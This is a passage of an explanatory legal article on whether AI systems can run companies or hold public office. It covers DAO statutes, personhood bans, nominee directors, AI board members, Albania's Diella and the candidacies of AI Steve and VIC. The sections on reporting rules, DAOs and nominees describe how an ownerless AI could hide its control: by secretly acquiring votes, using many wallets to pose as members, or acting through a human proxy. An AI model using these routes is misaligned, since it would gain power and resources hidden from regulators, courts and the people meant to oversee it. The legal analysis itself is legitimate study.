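The United States has instead narrowed its ownership reporting rules. Starting in January 2024, the Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies to tell FinCEN which individuals owned at least a quarter of the company or had substantial control over it. The rule covered roughly 32 million companies. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, so the rule applied only to foreign companies that register to do business there.

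A company with no members might have had no owner to report on the old form, but it still had to name the people in control, so its founder could only have left that answer blank or lied. Humans faced the penalties for lying, so even a founder who had left the company would have risked punishment. Now an American LLC can often exist without any government office knowing who owns or controls it, at least until it applies for a bank account and the bank asks for the name of a person who runs it.

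### Laws for organisations that run on a blockchain

Some US states have passed laws for companies that software partly governs, with decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) in mind. Members of a DAO typically vote with digital tokens, and the votes and rules run as programs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. Vermont created a form of LLC for blockchain businesses in 2018. Wyoming's 2021 law let a DAO's founders choose whether its members or an algorithm would manage it. Tennessee and Utah later passed their own laws.

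In an interview published by Cambridge University Press (2021), Bayern described the Vermont and Wyoming statutes as almost "safe harbors" for companies like his. That seems right about management, because Wyoming's law explicitly allowed a program to run a company. It is less clear about membership, because these laws are written for DAOs with members, whose votes the program mostly carries out. As first passed, Wyoming's law also dissolved a DAO that had approved no proposals and taken no action for a year, though an active AI would easily avoid that.

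In practice, the tokens might be more useful to an AI than the management rules. Whoever has the secret key to a wallet can vote with the tokens in it, so a program could acquire most of the votes in a DAO without disclosing that it was a program. In 2024, Wyoming added a nonprofit form that requires at least 100 members. If the organisers counted each wallet as a member, one program with 100 wallets could appear to meet that requirement. A court would count persons instead and might find none, but only if someone challenged the membership.

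### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

A few states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising legal personhood for an AI. It also covers plants, bodies of water and the weather, so legislators were probably at least as concerned about lawsuits on behalf of nature as about AI.

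These laws would defeat a lawsuit that an AI brought in its own name. They probably would not stop Bayern's method, because it only requires recognising the LLC as a legal person, which both states already do. An opponent could argue in Utah that treating an LLC with no members as valid amounts to recognising the AI that controls it, but a judge would have to look past the company's registration to agree.

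A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would deny AI systems legal personhood and bar them from owning property or serving as a director, officer or manager of a company. An appointment that broke this rule would have no legal effect. The bill might also undermine an operating agreement that handed every decision to a program. But a human manager who followed an AI's instructions would still be the manager.

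### Nominee directors

A nominee director appears on the register while somebody else makes the decisions. Nominees are legal in many countries, and some are appointed for ordinary reasons. An investor might put an employee on the board of a company it has funded, or a foreign business might hire a local resident because the law requires one. But the arrangement can also hide who controls the company. For an AI, a nominee is a human proxy who passes an identity check once and then keeps acting for it, for example by signing the accounts every year.

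The nominee has the same legal duties as any other director. British directors must use reasonable care and exercise independent judgment. A director can follow an AI's advice after considering it, but one who approves a payment without reading it risks having to compensate the company. The duty of independent judgment has an exception for acting as the company's constitution authorises, so the founders might try to write the AI's role into that document, but the duty of care would still apply.

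British law can also hold people responsible when they control a company through nominee directors. If a company's directors usually act on somebody's instructions, that person is a "shadow director" and can owe duties to the company too. But a shadow director has to be a person, so if a nominee follows the instructions of an AI without an owner, a court can hold only the nominee responsible.

This makes the nominee's position riskier than usual, and she may charge more for it. Like any proxy who holds an account, she could also take the money, and third parties will generally treat her decisions as the company's. A hidden human owner can protect himself by holding the shares, since shareholders can vote out a director. An AI cannot own shares in its own name, so it would need a second person to hold them, who could also betray it.

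Suppose the AI's company has $50,000 in the bank and pays its nominee director $2,000 a year. She could take the $50,000, which is 25 years' pay. The company could sue her for the money, but as its director she would decide whether to sue. The AI could appoint a second director to watch her, but that would double both the cost and the number of people who might reveal the arrangement.

### Programs in the boardroom

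Several companies have announced that an AI has joined their board. Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, said in 2014 that it had appointed a program called VITAL, which analysed potential investments. The firm later described VITAL as an observer. In 2024 International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, gave the same role to a system called Aiden Insight. An observer receives the board's papers and contributes to its discussions but has no vote, so the rules on directors do not apply to it.

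Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further in October 2025, announcing that an AI called SKAI would have a vote on its board. The legal basis for that vote is unclear. If the board has eight human members, SKAI's vote decides the outcome only when they split four to four, and the losing side could ask a court to disregard it. An AI observer without a vote could have more influence if the human members nearly always accept its analysis.

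### What public office requires

An AI cannot hold public office through a company, because only individuals can hold office. Candidates usually have to meet four kinds of requirement.

The first barrier is age. A US senator must be at least 30, and a program released in 2024 would reach that age in 2054 if its release counted as a birth. The second barrier is citizenship. A US senator must have been a citizen for nine years. Candidates for the British Parliament must be at least 18 and British or Irish, according to Euronews (2024), though some Commonwealth citizens also qualify. No country has a procedure for a program to acquire citizenship through birth, descent or naturalisation.

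Many places also require candidates to be voters. In Wyoming a candidate must be a "qualified elector", and the Powell Tribune reports that Chuck Gray, the state's chief election official, takes this to mean a real person. The last requirement is an oath. Albania's ministers swear theirs with a hand on the constitution, according to the Albanian Government's website. Legally, an oath marks the point at which a person takes on the duties of the office, so a program that failed the other three tests could recite the words but would have no duties to take on.

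### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a chatbot from the government's online services portal, as a minister who would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". But President Bajram Begaj's decree of 15 September appointing the cabinet did not list Diella among the ministers. Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* reports that the earlier decree appointing Rama had made him responsible for setting up and running the virtual ministry.

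Rama therefore held whatever legal power came with Diella. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) points out that Article 100 of the constitution requires members of Albania's cabinet to be natural persons. A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that the program had a real role in decisions, and an IT specialist it interviewed called Diella "just a chatbot".

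Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant parts of both decrees. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry, and given the prime minister a responsibility, with no basis in the constitution or the law. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026.

Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) gives the text of the court's announcement. The judges stated that using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. They then considered three grounds on which they might have reviewed the decrees, and found that none applied:

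- The court can review general rules, but this provision affected only the prime minister.
- It can settle disputes over powers between public bodies, but the members of parliament were not one of the bodies in dispute.
- It can decide whether an office-holder is eligible, but it found no actual office-holder to assess.

The court gave its full reasons on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that the court described Diella as a program without legal capacity or rights of its own, which the government uses as a tool to process data on public purchasing. The court found that the rules on who may be a minister did not apply to Diella, and that it was not a ministry because it had no staff structure, budget or legal responsibility. Two judges disagreed and would have struck the provisions down.

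The opposition lost, but Diella avoided the eligibility rules only because the court decided that it held no office. The decrees remain in force, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026), and they leave responsibility with Rama. If Diella ever rejected a company's bid for a contract, the company would have to challenge the human or public body that adopted the result.

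If Diella oversees tenders, whoever can change the program's instructions may have more influence over a tender than the minister whose name is on the decision. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that prosecutors were investigating alleged bid-rigging at the agency that built Diella. Nobody had been indicted, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect contracts. The government had still not set out in full how the program would oversee tenders.

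### AI Steve

Elections have tested the eligibility rules more directly. In Britain's July 2024 general election, businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve". An AI version of him would talk to constituents at any hour and help develop policies, while Endacott himself would attend Parliament, according to ITV's *'AI Steve' stands as MP candidate for Brighton Pavilion* (2024).

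Endacott appeared on the ballot with the surname "AI" and the first name "Steve". UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of Brighton Pavilion on 4 July 2024* shows that he received 179 of 52,363 votes (0.3%) and came last of eight candidates. According to CryptoRank, the Electoral Commission had already explained that Endacott would be the member of Parliament if AI Steve won. An AI's name could appear on the ballot because British law lets candidates use a name other than their legal one, and a qualified human had filled in the nomination form.

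### VIC and the "meat avatar"

Victor Miller, who ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, the same year, promised to hand over much more to VIC ("Virtual Integrated Citizen"), a chatbot he had built using OpenAI's technology. Miller would be its "meat avatar". He would attend ceremonies while the bot decided which laws to sign or veto, according to NewsNation's *AI chatbot on Wyoming ballot loses mayoral election*.

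Gray, Wyoming's secretary of state, told the city that VIC was ineligible because it was not a registered voter. The city clerk, Kristina Jones, had already certified the application and wrote back that she disagreed (Wolfson, 2024, *Cheyenne City Clerk Says Artificial Intelligence Candidate For Mayor Is OK*). In July, the county clerk, who was responsible for the ballot, ruled that no AI was running for office in the county (Lee, 2024, *Statement on Laramie County ballot and Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller*). Because Miller was a registered voter and VIC was not, only Miller's name went on the ballot.

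Lee knew about Miller's promise and quoted his phrase "meat avatar", but did not treat the promise as a reason to exclude him. In the August primary, Miller received 327 of 11,036 votes, about 3%, and finished fourth of six, according to GZERO Media's *The AI who lost an election*.

Miller tried again in 2026, this time for the US Senate. He asked to appear on the Republican primary ballot simply as "Victor". Sheridan Media's *Secretary Gray Denies AI on the Ballot* reports that Gray's office told him to resubmit the application under a name that met state law and to clarify that he was a qualified elector. He sued instead, and on 29 May a federal court refused to issue an emergency order in his favour. According to KOWB, the state says he never resubmitted the application.

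Victor's nephew Landon Miller made the same pledge to follow the AI and applied for a seat on Cheyenne's city council. *Cheyenne Artificial Intelligence Candidate Sues For Spot On The Ballot* (McFarland, 2026) reports that his registration succeeded. The two men applied for different offices, and Victor's dispute was formally about his name. The comparison is still useful because a human who has promised to obey a bot meets Gray's requirement that a candidate "must be a human being, not an AI bot" (quoted in Wyoming Public Media, *Secretary of state rejects AI from registering for U.S. Senate*, 2026).

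### Holding an office and controlling the person who holds it

Requirements of age, citizenship, registration and an oath don't address whose advice a candidate will take. An eligibility rule about advisers would be hard to write, because politicians have always followed party leaders, donors, religious teachers and spouses. It would also give the officials who enforced it a dangerous amount of control over elections. Company law has the same limit. In Delaware, for example, a director must be a natural person, and a director who never disagrees with an AI still meets that requirement.

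Whether an AI holds an office or only controls the person who holds it still matters in practice. Suppose Miller had won in Cheyenne and let VIC sign laws electronically without him. Anyone harmed by one of those laws could have argued that the mayor had never signed it. If Miller had instead read VIC's answer and signed the law himself, his signature would have been valid, whatever his reasons.

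Miller could also have stopped following VIC's decisions. Voters cannot normally sue a politician to enforce a campaign promise, and VIC could not sue anyone. OpenAI shut VIC down in 2024, Wyoming Public Media reports, and Miller went on to work on a custom system. If that had happened after he took office, he would have remained mayor of Cheyenne without VIC. An AI that controls an office through a human depends on that person continuing to obey it, and usually on a company being willing to run the model.

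Other laws apply to the human's conduct in office. If an AI paid a councillor to vote a certain way, she could go to prison for bribery even though the AI could not. A director who approved a ruinous contract without reading it could be liable to the company. But these laws punish corruption and carelessness, and may not apply to an official who follows an AI's advice because she honestly believes it is better than her staff's.

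A councillor could end up in the same position without making a promise like Miller's. The Oxford Law Blogs post warned in 2016 that people could become complacent about useful software and leave it "de facto in charge of companies". Many of the analysts in Herdagdelen and colleagues' experiment followed an AI's recommendation and later thought of the choice as their own. A law could require officials to disclose when an AI had made a decision for them. Politicians like Miller could easily comply because they already advertise their reliance on AI, but a councillor who believed she had made the decision herself would not report it.
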